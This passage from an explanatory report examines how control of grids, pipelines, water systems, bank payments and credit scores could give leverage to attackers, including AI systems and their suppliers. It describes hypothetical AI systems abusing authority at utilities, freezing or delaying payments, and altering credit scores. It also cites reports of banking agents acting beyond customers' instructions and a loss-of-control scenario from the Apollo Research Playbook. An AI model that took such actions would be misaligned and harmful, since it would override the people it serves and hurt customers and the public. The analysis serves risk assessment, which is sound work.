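Those figures come to about $143 per person per day. US electricity use, including offices and factories, averages about 33 kilowatt-hours per person per day. The estimate therefore implies a value of lost load of about $4,300 per megawatt-hour, less than half the $10,000 used in the earlier examples. At $10,000, the same blackout would reach $100 billion in three days. As a rough check, Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the Iberian blackout in Spain at €1.6 billion, or about €7,800 per megawatt-hour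 if the average customer went without power for eight hours. The week in GovAI's estimate may therefore be too long, but even three days without power for 100 million people would be about 15 times the Iberian outage in person-days.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The main difficulty appears to be coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This is reassuring about outsiders, who would have to break into each utility, but less so about a common supplier whose AI system already had authority to act at hundreds of utilities. The utilities would have given that system much of the access it needed when they installed it. AI agents might also become good at coordinating many simultaneous tasks.

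GovAI considers an attack causing $100 billion in damage a poor trigger for costly precautions. An AI system that let unskilled people carry one out would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere, and leading states may already be capable of one but hold back for fear of retaliation. A $10 billion attack looks qualitatively easier and may be a better threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which an outage cuts off three to five gigawatts of demand and about a million customers. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage would reach $10 billion in eight to 14 days. The paper also describes an attacker who wants a "credible, quickly-activatable option" to black out part of the US grid in a future crisis. Such an option would give its holder leverage as long as the other side knew about it and couldn't remove it.

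The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes a much longer shortage in which AI systems disrupt grids and 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. The Playbook uses economic impact to compare the severity and persistence of such scenarios, but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

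The EU and the US together use roughly 1,700 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) in three months, so the shortage would be 85 to 255 TWh. GovAI's week-long blackout would lose about 23 TWh. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the Playbook's shortage would cost between $850 billion and $2.55 trillion. This rough estimate uses the earlier example's price and is not the Playbook's own result. It is probably too high, because that price suits sudden blackouts better than a long shortage that people can plan for. In the summer after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's government ordered large electricity users around Tokyo to cut their peak demand by 15%. They moved shifts to weekends and turned down air conditioning, and the region avoided rolling blackouts that summer. A 15% shortage would do far more harm if an AI system chose which customers to cut off and kept changing which ones.

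The three-month duration is harder to justify. Engineers restored the Iberian grid from a total blackout in less than a day. A shortage could last a whole season on two continents only if something destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers, or left operators with control software they couldn't trust and no way to run the grid without it. The second possibility depends almost entirely on how many operators can still run the grid by hand. Neither has happened on anything like this scale, and as of March 2026 the US had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

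### Colonial Pipeline

Criminals have already extracted money from Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network, where a gang called DarkSide had copied data and encrypted computers. Investigators found no sign that the gang had reached the software that ran the pipeline. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* is therefore misleading when it describes the ransomware as attacking the company's "computerised equipment" and forcing it to shut down its fuel lines.

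Colonial's staff shut down the pipeline within about an hour of finding the ransom note. Chief executive Joseph Blount told Congress that they did so to contain the attack, because they didn't know how far the intruders had got. According to news reports, the company also worried that it couldn't bill its customers. In either case, working equipment stood idle because of trouble in the office computers. Somebody who wanted to stop a service might only need to make its operator doubt the control software, much as the FAA grounded flights because controllers couldn't rely on their data.

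The company paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin the next day and received a decryption tool, but it was so slow that staff relied largely on their own backups. The pipeline restarted on May 12. By then panic buying had emptied thousands of petrol stations, even though fuel depots had started the week with stock. In June the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin, which had fallen in value to about $2.3 million.

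The ransom was little more than a day's revenue for Colonial, which took in about $1.3 billion a year. Drivers and airlines together lost far more, but the gang was bargaining only with the company. A holder who wanted concessions from society would have had to bargain with the government, which was already hunting for the gang. DarkSide announced that it wanted money, not trouble for society. Within about a week it said it was closing down, though a foreign state or an AI system might be harder to frighten.

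### Attacks on water systems

*A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, says that significant cyberattacks hit water plants in 12 US states in July 2026 and that Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for several days that month. It presents the water attacks as part of the same conflict but doesn't directly attribute them to Iran. It calls the British incident the most successful known attack of its kind, which must be a narrow category, since hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015.

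US agencies have described an earlier campaign in more detail. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The group put a political message on the controller's screen but made no demand that the utility could have met. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and residents still had water.

An attacker who controls one town's water has little leverage over the country, since the United States has about 50,000 community water systems. But the same group broke into at least 75 controllers in about three months, including at least 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. It chose them because an Israeli company, Unitronics, made them, and the utilities that owned them had little else in common.

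## Banking and payments

Banks have much less to fall back on than the Aliquippa pumping station, which staff could run by hand. Card payments and transfers between banks both work by changing records, and for the largest payments, software also sets the order of those changes.

### Settlement and the order of payments

If a customer of Bank A pays 100 to a customer of Bank B, Bank A owes Bank B 100. The central bank settles this debt by moving 100 from Bank A's central bank account to Bank B's. Bankers call the money in these accounts reserves.

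Banks could wait until evening and pay only the differences between what they owe each other. This requires few reserves, but a bank may fail before it pays. In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt after it had received marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. Most large economies have since adopted real-time gross settlement, in which the central bank settles each large payment separately, in full and irrevocably.

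Settling each payment separately takes more reserves than netting them, and payments can get stuck. Suppose banks A, B and C each hold 20 in reserves, and A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100. If the software settles payments one at a time and in full, none of the banks can pay, even though all three are solvent.

Software that looks at the whole queue can settle all three payments at the same instant. For each bank:

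closing balance = opening balance + payments in − payments out = 20 + 100 − 100 = 20

No balance falls below zero, so everything clears. The Bank of England's settlement system and CHIPS, a private American system for large dollar payments, both search for offsetting payments like these. The jam also depends on banks having to pay in full. If they could pay in instalments, A would send 20, B would then send 40, C would then send 60, and four more instalments would clear the rest.

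Whoever controls the queue can stop all three banks' payments by holding back one. If the controller marks C's payment to A as "under review", paying B would leave A at 20 − 100 = −80 at the end of the day. The software would therefore refuse A's payment too, and B would have no money to pay C. B would see only that A hadn't paid, so A would look like the bank in trouble, although the controller had blocked money on its way to A.

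A central bank can get around this by lending A 80 until C's payment arrives. The Federal Reserve did something similar after September 11, 2001, when damage in lower Manhattan left the Bank of New York able to receive payments but hardly able to send them. Other banks held back their own payments because they didn't know when their money would come. The Fed lent about $45 billion on September 12, compared with a few hundred million on a normal day, and payments kept moving. Such lending should also work against a hostile controller, unless the controller runs the central bank's ledger too.

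### Freezing, delaying, moving and altering

Freezing an account is the most selective kind of control. The customer notices the next time they try to pay, and the bank can lift the freeze within minutes. Proving that a freeze is wrongful takes much longer, because banks freeze accounts legitimately every day and money-laundering law often forbids them to explain why. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze about 280 accounts under emergency powers during the truckers' protests in Ottawa. They released most of them within about ten days, but it took until January 2024 for a federal court to rule that the government had used those powers unreasonably. A fraud model with authority to refuse payments already exercises a small version of this control, and a wrongful refusal would look like any other fraud alert.

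Central bank staff would notice a general stoppage of payments within minutes, but if an AI system delayed only one company's payments, the delay could pass for a fault or a fraud check for days. Releasing the payments later would not undo the harm caused by the delay. When the Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours in October 2014, staff kept it open into the evening and settled every payment that day, but some people still couldn't complete house purchases on time.

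BNY (formerly the Bank of New York) uses an AI agent to validate payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, and restricts what company information its agents can see. These restrictions limit what an agent could steal or leak, but an agent could still hold up a legitimate payment if it can reject instructions.

Rapid transfers of money or assets are hard to undo, even though they are easy to notice. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million. Citibank found the mistake by the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and it took two years and a federal appeals court ruling for the bank to win the right to that money. Those lenders were investment firms that American courts could reach, but a thief or a foreign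 state might be out of reach.

Altering records can go undetected longer than other kinds of interference with banks. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Their malware deleted traces of the orders, so staff in Dhaka took days to work out what had happened. By then $81 million had reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared.

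Two banks that trade with each other both keep records, so a daily comparison should expose a false entry, but a customer has only old statements to compare with the bank's ledger. If a bank handles 20 million payments a day and discovers that balances were corrupted five days ago, restoring the last clean backup would also erase 100 million genuine payments, which staff would have to process again in the right order.

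A frozen account, like a lockout from an identity service, is well suited to bargaining because whoever froze it can offer to restore access. An intruder who altered records and kept the only correct copy would have similar leverage. Rapid transfers are more useful for theft than for extortion, since the money is already gone.

### AI agents inside customers' accounts

In October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks had detected AI agents they hadn't vetted operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customers had given them access. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that links financial apps to banks. Customers either give Plaid their login details or approve the connection through the bank's own portal. Most banks' rules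 require a human to log in.

Axios also reported that some agents appeared to act beyond their instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that Reuters separately confirmed that banks were blocking agents, while the claim about exceeding instructions came only from Axios and its unnamed sources. Axios reporter Madison Mills described an agent phoning a bank to complain without consulting the account holder, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy*. She added that agents weren't hacking or draining accounts and were largely doing what customers had asked. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

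A bank may be unable to tell from its own data whether an AI agent is authorised to act for a customer. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, and one bank official told Axios that it was hard to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. Panellists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* described the same problem with fraud defences, which banks designed around human behaviour.

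Most of the banks have responded by separating permission to read from permission to act. Citigroup lets approved services read account data but doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Charles Schwab is building a connection through which agents can check balances but not move money. Meanwhile, it blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to its chief executive. That is few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, but Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises. Robinhood, another broker, lets agents act, but only in separate accounts with spending limits and a kill switch.

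Customers may have to bear the losses. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* interprets the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act to mean that a bank does not have to refund money moved by an agent that the customer gave access to their account. IBTimes UK says more cautiously that responsibility would depend on the circumstances and the contracts.

An agent that many people use could also give its supplier leverage over banks. Suppose one company's agent manages $20 billion of deposits at a single bank. The bank earns three percentage points more on that money than it pays depositors, or $600 million a year. Moving the deposits elsewhere would cost the agent's supplier almost nothing, so K is roughly zero and the earlier bargaining formula gives the supplier $300 million a year. The supplier would hardly need to threaten anyone, because it could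 sell the bank a better place in the agent's recommendations, as price-comparison sites do now. The bank can block the agent, as several banks have done, but customers who like the agent may then move their money themselves.

### How fast agents could drain a bank

In an essay on September 27, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described how banks would lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out if every household had an AI agent that moved its money to accounts paying more. The average American current account pays 0.1% interest, while online banks and financial apps pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $330 to $500, but most people never get round to moving their money.

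American households hold about $5.4 trillion in current accounts and cash, according to World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利*. Paying 3.3% on all of it instead of 0.1% would cost banks about $173 billion a year, and paying 5% would cost $265 billion, roughly what all US banks earned in 2024. These figures are upper limits, because some of the $5.4 trillion is banknotes and the banks now offering 5% couldn't keep doing so if trillions arrived. Money that moves to an online bank stays in the banking system, so the immediate danger is to the bank it leaves.

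Slok's agents would be seeking higher interest, whereas depositors in an ordinary run fear losing their money, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost less than $17 billion in deposits over ten days. Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure* uses the $42 billion figure to argue that agents could make runs even faster.

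Household agents would find it hard to match the $42 billion withdrawal from Silicon Valley Bank, which would take 4.2 million transfers at $10,000 each. The bank's large accounts averaged around $4 million, so about 10,000 of them could have withdrawn that much. Many American transfers between banks also travel in batches, and banks cap how much a retail customer can send in a day, so an agent can decide in a second and still wait until the next day for the money to move. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), a simulation in which language models play the depositors, includes limits on how many withdrawals a bank can process.

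AI agents that manage companies' money are more worrying than those that manage households' money. A company can hold millions in one account, far above the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers, so it has good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and it can wire the money out within minutes. A household with $10,000 is fully insured and has no such reason, so an agent that understood deposit insurance might keep its customer's money in place when a frightened person would withdraw it.

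Higher interest rates alone have already drawn a lot of money out of banks, without AI agents. From April 2022, after the Fed began raising rates, $860 billion left American banks, two-thirds of it before Silicon Valley Bank failed, according to research by Koont, Santos and Zingales summarised in Patria.cz's *Víkendář*. Most of it probably went to money market funds. Banks can slow such losses by paying depositors higher interest, which reduces profits but doesn't make a bank fail overnight.

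Bankers mostly dismiss the larger fear, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026) reports that the head of PNC expects open banking, which lets customers share account data with other companies, to matter more than AI. Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that Bank of America analysts take the threat to bank margins seriously but also expect banks to build their own AI tools. Muse may not yet be able to do what Slok describes. Plaid's announcement mentions viewing balances and transactions but not making transfers, and Slok wrote only that transfers may come soon.

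A false alarm could turn this slow movement into a run. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, recalls an 1814 fraud in which a man in uniform falsely reported in Dover that Napoleon was dead, and London share prices jumped. Danielsson argues that a convincing fake video about a failing bank could now have the same effect worldwide within seconds, before anyone could check it.

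### Models that react alike

In 2024, Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, a researcher at the Bank of Canada, argued more broadly that AI could speed up financial crises. When markets come under stress, each bank or fund must either stay, which calms the market, or run, which adds to the stress. If others are going to run, those who run first lose least. AI that is good at predicting others will reach that conclusion sooner, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. In normal times, the same skill steadies markets, because AI spots small mispricings and trades them away. Their theory is therefore consistent with long calm periods followed by more violent crises, and the calm would make people trust the models more.

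Similar models make the selling feed on itself. Suppose several funds follow the same rule and sell £100 million of a bond for every 1% fall in its price, and each £1 billion of sales lowers the price another 0.5%. With ten such funds, a 1% fall leads to £1 billion of sales and a further fall of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on until the price has lost 2%. For n funds:

total fall = 1% / (1 − 0.05n)

With 16 funds, the same shock causes a 5% fall, and with 20, the selling continues until someone outside the group buys. No fund has malfunctioned, and a supervisor who tested each model separately would find nothing wrong.

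In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly concluded that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee considers their use in systemically important functions limited so far, and is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are deepening connections between firms through "common technologies and providers".

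A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority updates the 2024 figures on delegation. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set limits, and 22% had conditionally autonomous ones. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than one firm in ten uses or plans to use agents to execute trades or initiate payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

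Dependence on suppliers has grown faster than autonomy. The three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, up from 73%, and the three largest model providers for 54%, up from 44%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the sample and questions changed between surveys, so the exact increases are uncertain. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that can't explain its supplier's model will struggle to tell whether a rival's model would react the same way.

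In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, listed correlated behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers among AI's main risks to financial stability, and in 2026 it published 12 practices for responsible adoption. The International Monetary Fund was more optimistic about AI's effect on ordinary trading in its October 2024 stability report, but it advised exchanges to review their circuit breakers, the rules that pause trading when prices move too far. Such pauses can work, as in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when an exchange halted one stock-index contract for five seconds and prices soon began to recover. Bank withdrawals have no such pause, and a bank that imposed one would probably make its depositors more afraid.

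A supplier might also use its position quietly. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier told central bankers in August 2026 that AI providers could gain power to shape financial products "in ways no outside party can observe", according to American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*. A bank might act on a supplier's advice only after several other models agree with it. That agreement is weak evidence if the models share training data or an underlying model, and the bank's staff may no longer be able to follow the reasoning themselves.

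### The case for AI in banks

Stopping fraud is the best argument for giving AI authority over payments. Financial crime costs Britain about £15 billion a year, according to an official quoted by Legal 500, and American consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the year to September 2024. The Treasury's figure is better evidence than endorsements from consultancies such as BCG, which sells advice to banks and calls AI a powerful tool against scams in *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams* (2026).

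Speed also helps defenders against fraud, because a person has no time to examine a payment that settles in seconds. Accuracy matters even more. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent and a model catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 4,995 honest customers' payments. A model that catches the same fraud but wrongly refuses only 0.1% blocks 999.

A bank that removed the better fraud model would have to accept more fraud or refuse thousands more honest customers. It could keep an older model ready and have staff review doubtful payments, but criminals would notice the weaker defence. The bank therefore benefits from the better model but also depends on it, and this dependence grows as criminals use AI themselves. A plausible compromise for stability is to let models detect trouble and briefly pause suspicious payments, while people decide on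 long freezes and large transfers. A brief pause does limited harm if the model is wrong, although someone who controlled the model could keep renewing the pause.

### What financial sanctions achieved

Governments have already used control of payments to demand concessions. In March 2012, under EU law, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks. SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks, so a disconnected bank keeps its funds but has to arrange each foreign payment by slower and less trusted means. Iran's oil exports more than halved between 2011 and 2013, and in a 2015 agreement Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Nobody can say how much the disconnection contributed, because Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in the same period and the United States threatened other buyers. Most of the banks returned to the network in 2016, but SWIFT suspended several again in 2018, after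 the United States left the agreement. Iran later enriched uranium to a higher level than it had before the agreement.

The EU made SWIFT remove seven Russian banks in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and others later. It initially spared Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and Gazprombank because Europeans needed them to pay for Russian gas, so K in the bargaining formula was too high. The exclusions made trade slower and more expensive, and together with other sanctions they contributed to a brief financial panic, but they didn't end the war. Russia's economy shrank by between 1% and 2% in 2022, far less than forecasters had expected, and grew the next year, helped by high oil prices and military spending.

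Russia had also prepared a fallback by building a domestic system to process card payments after Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014. When both companies suspended their Russian business in 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued stopped working abroad but kept working in Russian shops because the domestic system processed the payments.

Individuals have far fewer alternatives. In 2025 the United States sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, mostly over its investigations of Israelis and Americans. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, which doesn't rule out the loss of one official's account. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that Amazon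 and PayPal had closed his accounts, that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France, and that even some banks outside the United States were closing the accounts of people under sanctions. European law didn't require those banks to do so, but they feared losing access to dollars or American customers.

The sanctions made ordinary life hard for the officials and frightened some of the court's staff and partners, but by the end of 2025 the court had not withdrawn its arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, but that won't restore sanctioned judges' access to credit cards.

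Banks apply sanctions largely through software that compares customers' names with lists, and many buy those lists from the same few companies. Someone who could add a name to a shared list could therefore get a person shut out of many banks without a government order. World-Check, a database that banks use for this, wrongly listed a London mosque under terrorism. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, though it never confirmed that the database was the reason. The mosque learned of the entry from a journalist and won an apology and £10,000 from the database's owner in 2017.

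## Credit scoring

A false entry on a shared sanctions list can shut a person out of banking completely. Credit scores usually have less drastic effects, but on far more people. A credit score is a credit agency's or lender's numerical estimate of how likely a person is to repay, and software may refuse anyone whose score is too low. Somebody who could change those scores would have leverage over individuals without interrupting any service.

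### From a credit file to a refusal

Lenders regularly tell credit agencies how much each customer owes and whether they have paid on time. An agency such as Equifax, one of the three large ones in the United States, combines these reports into a file on each person. To build a scoring model, statisticians might take files from two years ago and look up which borrowers later fell seriously behind. The traditional method, logistic regression, then estimates the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum, with one term for each fact in the file. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that 30 borrowers repay for every one who doesn't.

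A simple formula converts the odds into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Whoever designs the scale chooses how many points double the odds and which score represents which odds. Suppose 20 points double the odds, and a score of 600 means 30 to 1:

factor = 20 / ln 2 = 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9

An applicant with odds of 15 to 1 then scores 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 15 = 580. Because the model adds up its terms, each fact in the file can be worth a fixed number of points. For example, everyone might start with 520 points, and an applicant might get 45 more for no missed payments, 20 for low card balances and 15 for an old account, for a total of 600. If one missed payment reduces the 45 to 25, the score drops to 580 and the odds halve.

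The lender also sets a cut-off score of 590, where the odds of repayment are about 21 to 1. At those odds, a lender breaks even if it earns $500 on a good loan and loses about $10,600 on a bad one. The lender therefore refuses the applicant with 580 points. A scoring model may have permission only to read files and produce a score, but if the lender's software applies the cut-off automatically, changing the score changes the decision.

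A shift of ten points changes the decision only for people near the cut-off:

| Correct score | Odds of repayment | Correct decision | With 10 points removed | With 10 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 585 | 18 to 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 595 | 25 to 1 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| 605 | 36 to 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

If a lender's cutoff is 590 and 6,000 of its 100,000 applicants have correct scores between 590 and 599, subtracting ten points from every score makes the lender refuse all 6,000, even though they would have been profitable customers on average.

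Changing the scale's settings can cause such a shift without any change to the model. *Scorecard*, by the software company Datrics, gives an example in which 20 points also double the odds but a score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1. On that scale, an applicant with odds of 30 to 1 scores 585. Replacing 30 with 50 in the settings would therefore lower everyone's score by about 15 points. This conversion gets less scrutiny than the models do. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025), which proposes a curved formula for fitting a machine-learning score to an older scale, describes the literature on this step as rather sparse.

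### Leverage over chosen people

Tampering with one applicant's credit score is harder to notice than a blackout. If someone lowers only that score, the lender keeps making loans and its totals look normal. The applicant gets the same refusal letter as thousands of people who really were poor risks.

This also costs the controller very little. Turning away one good applicant costs the lender perhaps $500 in profit, and may cost whoever controls the model nothing. But if a lower score raises the interest rate on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage from 6.5% to 7%, the borrower pays about $100 more a month, or $36,000 over the life of the loan. With K at zero, the earlier bargaining formula gives a concession worth $18,000. A controller might prefer a favour to money, such as a journalist dropping a story or an official approving a contract.

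Secretly lowering someone's credit score can punish or exclude them, but it can't extract anything from them, because they can't give in to a demand they haven't heard. Once the controller makes a demand, the target can report it to the police, even if the reduction itself is hard to prove. Rumour might work better than an explicit demand. If people came to believe that criticising a company lowered their scores, some would keep quiet even if the company never changed a score.

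As Emerson's theory predicts, the target's dependence varies with the alternatives. Going to another lender helps only if that lender uses a different score. American mortgage lenders have traditionally bought scores from all three large agencies and used the middle one, which is a good defence against one bad supplier. Suppose an applicant's scores are 594, 596 and 599, and somebody takes ten points off the 596. The middle score is then 594, which is still above a cut-off of 590. A phone company deciding on a cheap contract is less likely to pay for three scores.

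### Housing, insurance, phones and jobs

Credit files affect much more than loans. Equifax sells its reports to businesses deciding whether to offer people loans, jobs or housing, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025). Many American insurers use credit information to set premiums. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

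American law restricts some of these uses more than others. Employers need a person's written permission to see a credit report, and the version they get has no score. About a dozen states also limit the jobs for which employers may check credit. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit history. Landlords face fewer limits, though in California they must let tenants with rent subsidies offer evidence other than their credit history that they can pay.

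Employers see a person's credit file but not their credit score, so someone who controlled only the scoring model couldn't use it to keep that person out of a job. But a false debt in the file could affect the person's chances of getting a job, a flat and a loan.

### The Equifax error of 2022

An accident at Equifax shows how long wrong credit scores can go unannounced. On March 17, 2022, the company put test code into a live scoring server. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one, for example when checking whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB says the fault lasted until April 8, while Equifax gives April 6.

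Equifax (2022) reported that just under 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, but did not say in which direction. If both figures are right, many of those scores were probably too high, and lenders may have accepted some people they would normally have refused. Most errors were smaller. A letter from three members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022) cited a press report that one big bank had found wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, off by an average of eight points.

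Equifax reportedly began warning lenders in May, and the public learned the details in August, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Equifax advised people who thought the error had affected them to ask their lender. The information in their credit reports had not changed, so anyone who followed the standard advice to check their report would have found nothing wrong.

It is still unclear how much harm the error did. Equifax expected that few people had received a different decision, while the CFPB thought thousands might have been offered worse terms. The error also reached insurers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*.

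Equifax paid a $15 million federal penalty for its credit score error and its handling of disputes, and paid New York $725,000 over the error, according to Legal Newsline's *Equifax settles with NY Attorney General over inaccurate credit score reporting* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that the company later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action covering about four million people. The class includes anyone for whom Equifax reported a score or underlying figure changed by the error. The settlement works out to $25 per person before lawyers' fees, but only those who file a claim will be paid. Equifax denies liability, and the court has scheduled a final hearing for January 22, 2027, according to Kiplinger's *Equifax $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*.

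People can see a false entry in their credit file more easily than a faulty score, but the CFPB found that false entries were often hard to correct. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, the company that had supplied the information replied with a two-digit code, which Equifax accepted without any review. A debt that Equifax had deleted as wrong could reappear when the lender sold it to another collector. Somebody who could send false records through a lender's account would therefore have met few checks. The CFPB ordered Equifax to change these procedures, and Equifax agreed without admitting or denying the findings.

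### China's blacklist of debtors

Chinese courts openly use a blacklist to make people obey their rulings. The Supreme People's Court launched the online list in 2013 to name people and companies that refuse to comply, mostly by not paying what they owe. It publishes their names and partly hidden identity numbers, according to Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets or serve as company executives.

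By June 2018 the courts had added 10.59 million names to the blacklist, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). The restrictions had blocked 11.22 million flight bookings and 4.27 million rail trips, and 2.46 million individuals had complied with court rulings, up from 580,000 at the end of 2016. The court credits the blacklist with the payments, but some debtors would have paid eventually anyway, and the figures include no comparison with similar debtors whom the courts didn't list. Even if the blacklist caused all the payments, more than three-quarters of the listings had not led to payment.

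China has no single national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many Western accounts describe one. Its social credit system is a patchwork of court and agency blacklists, compliance records mainly about companies, and local experiments, a few of which gave residents points. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for a government score, is a private company's product. The debtor blacklist is part of the wider system, but people are put on it through a court case and aren't given a score.

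In principle, the list is for people who can pay but won't. The Supreme People's Court distinguishes them from debtors with no assets left, according to GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*. The distinction matters for leverage as well as fairness, because a travel ban can't make people pay if they have no money.

Unlike people whose scores are secretly lowered, debtors on the blacklist know that they are on it, who put them there and what they must do to get off. The courts depend on ticket software to apply the blacklist, so a false entry could stop a person from travelling.

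### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. The rule left a gap in credit scoring. A credit agency could say it only calculated a number and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say it didn't know how the agency calculated the number.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, if banks give the score a "determining role" in granting credit (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). It relied on the German judges' account that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases,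 according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception to the prohibition.

A bank can try to avoid the ruling by having an employee confirm each refusal. If the employee almost always agrees with the score, the score arguably still has a determining role, but to prove it, someone would have to collect data on how often the employee agrees.

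According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the agency that had assessed the Austrian phone customer, must explain to her which of her data it used and how, in terms she can understand. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be a suitable way to do this. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had an unusually clear reason to suspect that something was wrong.

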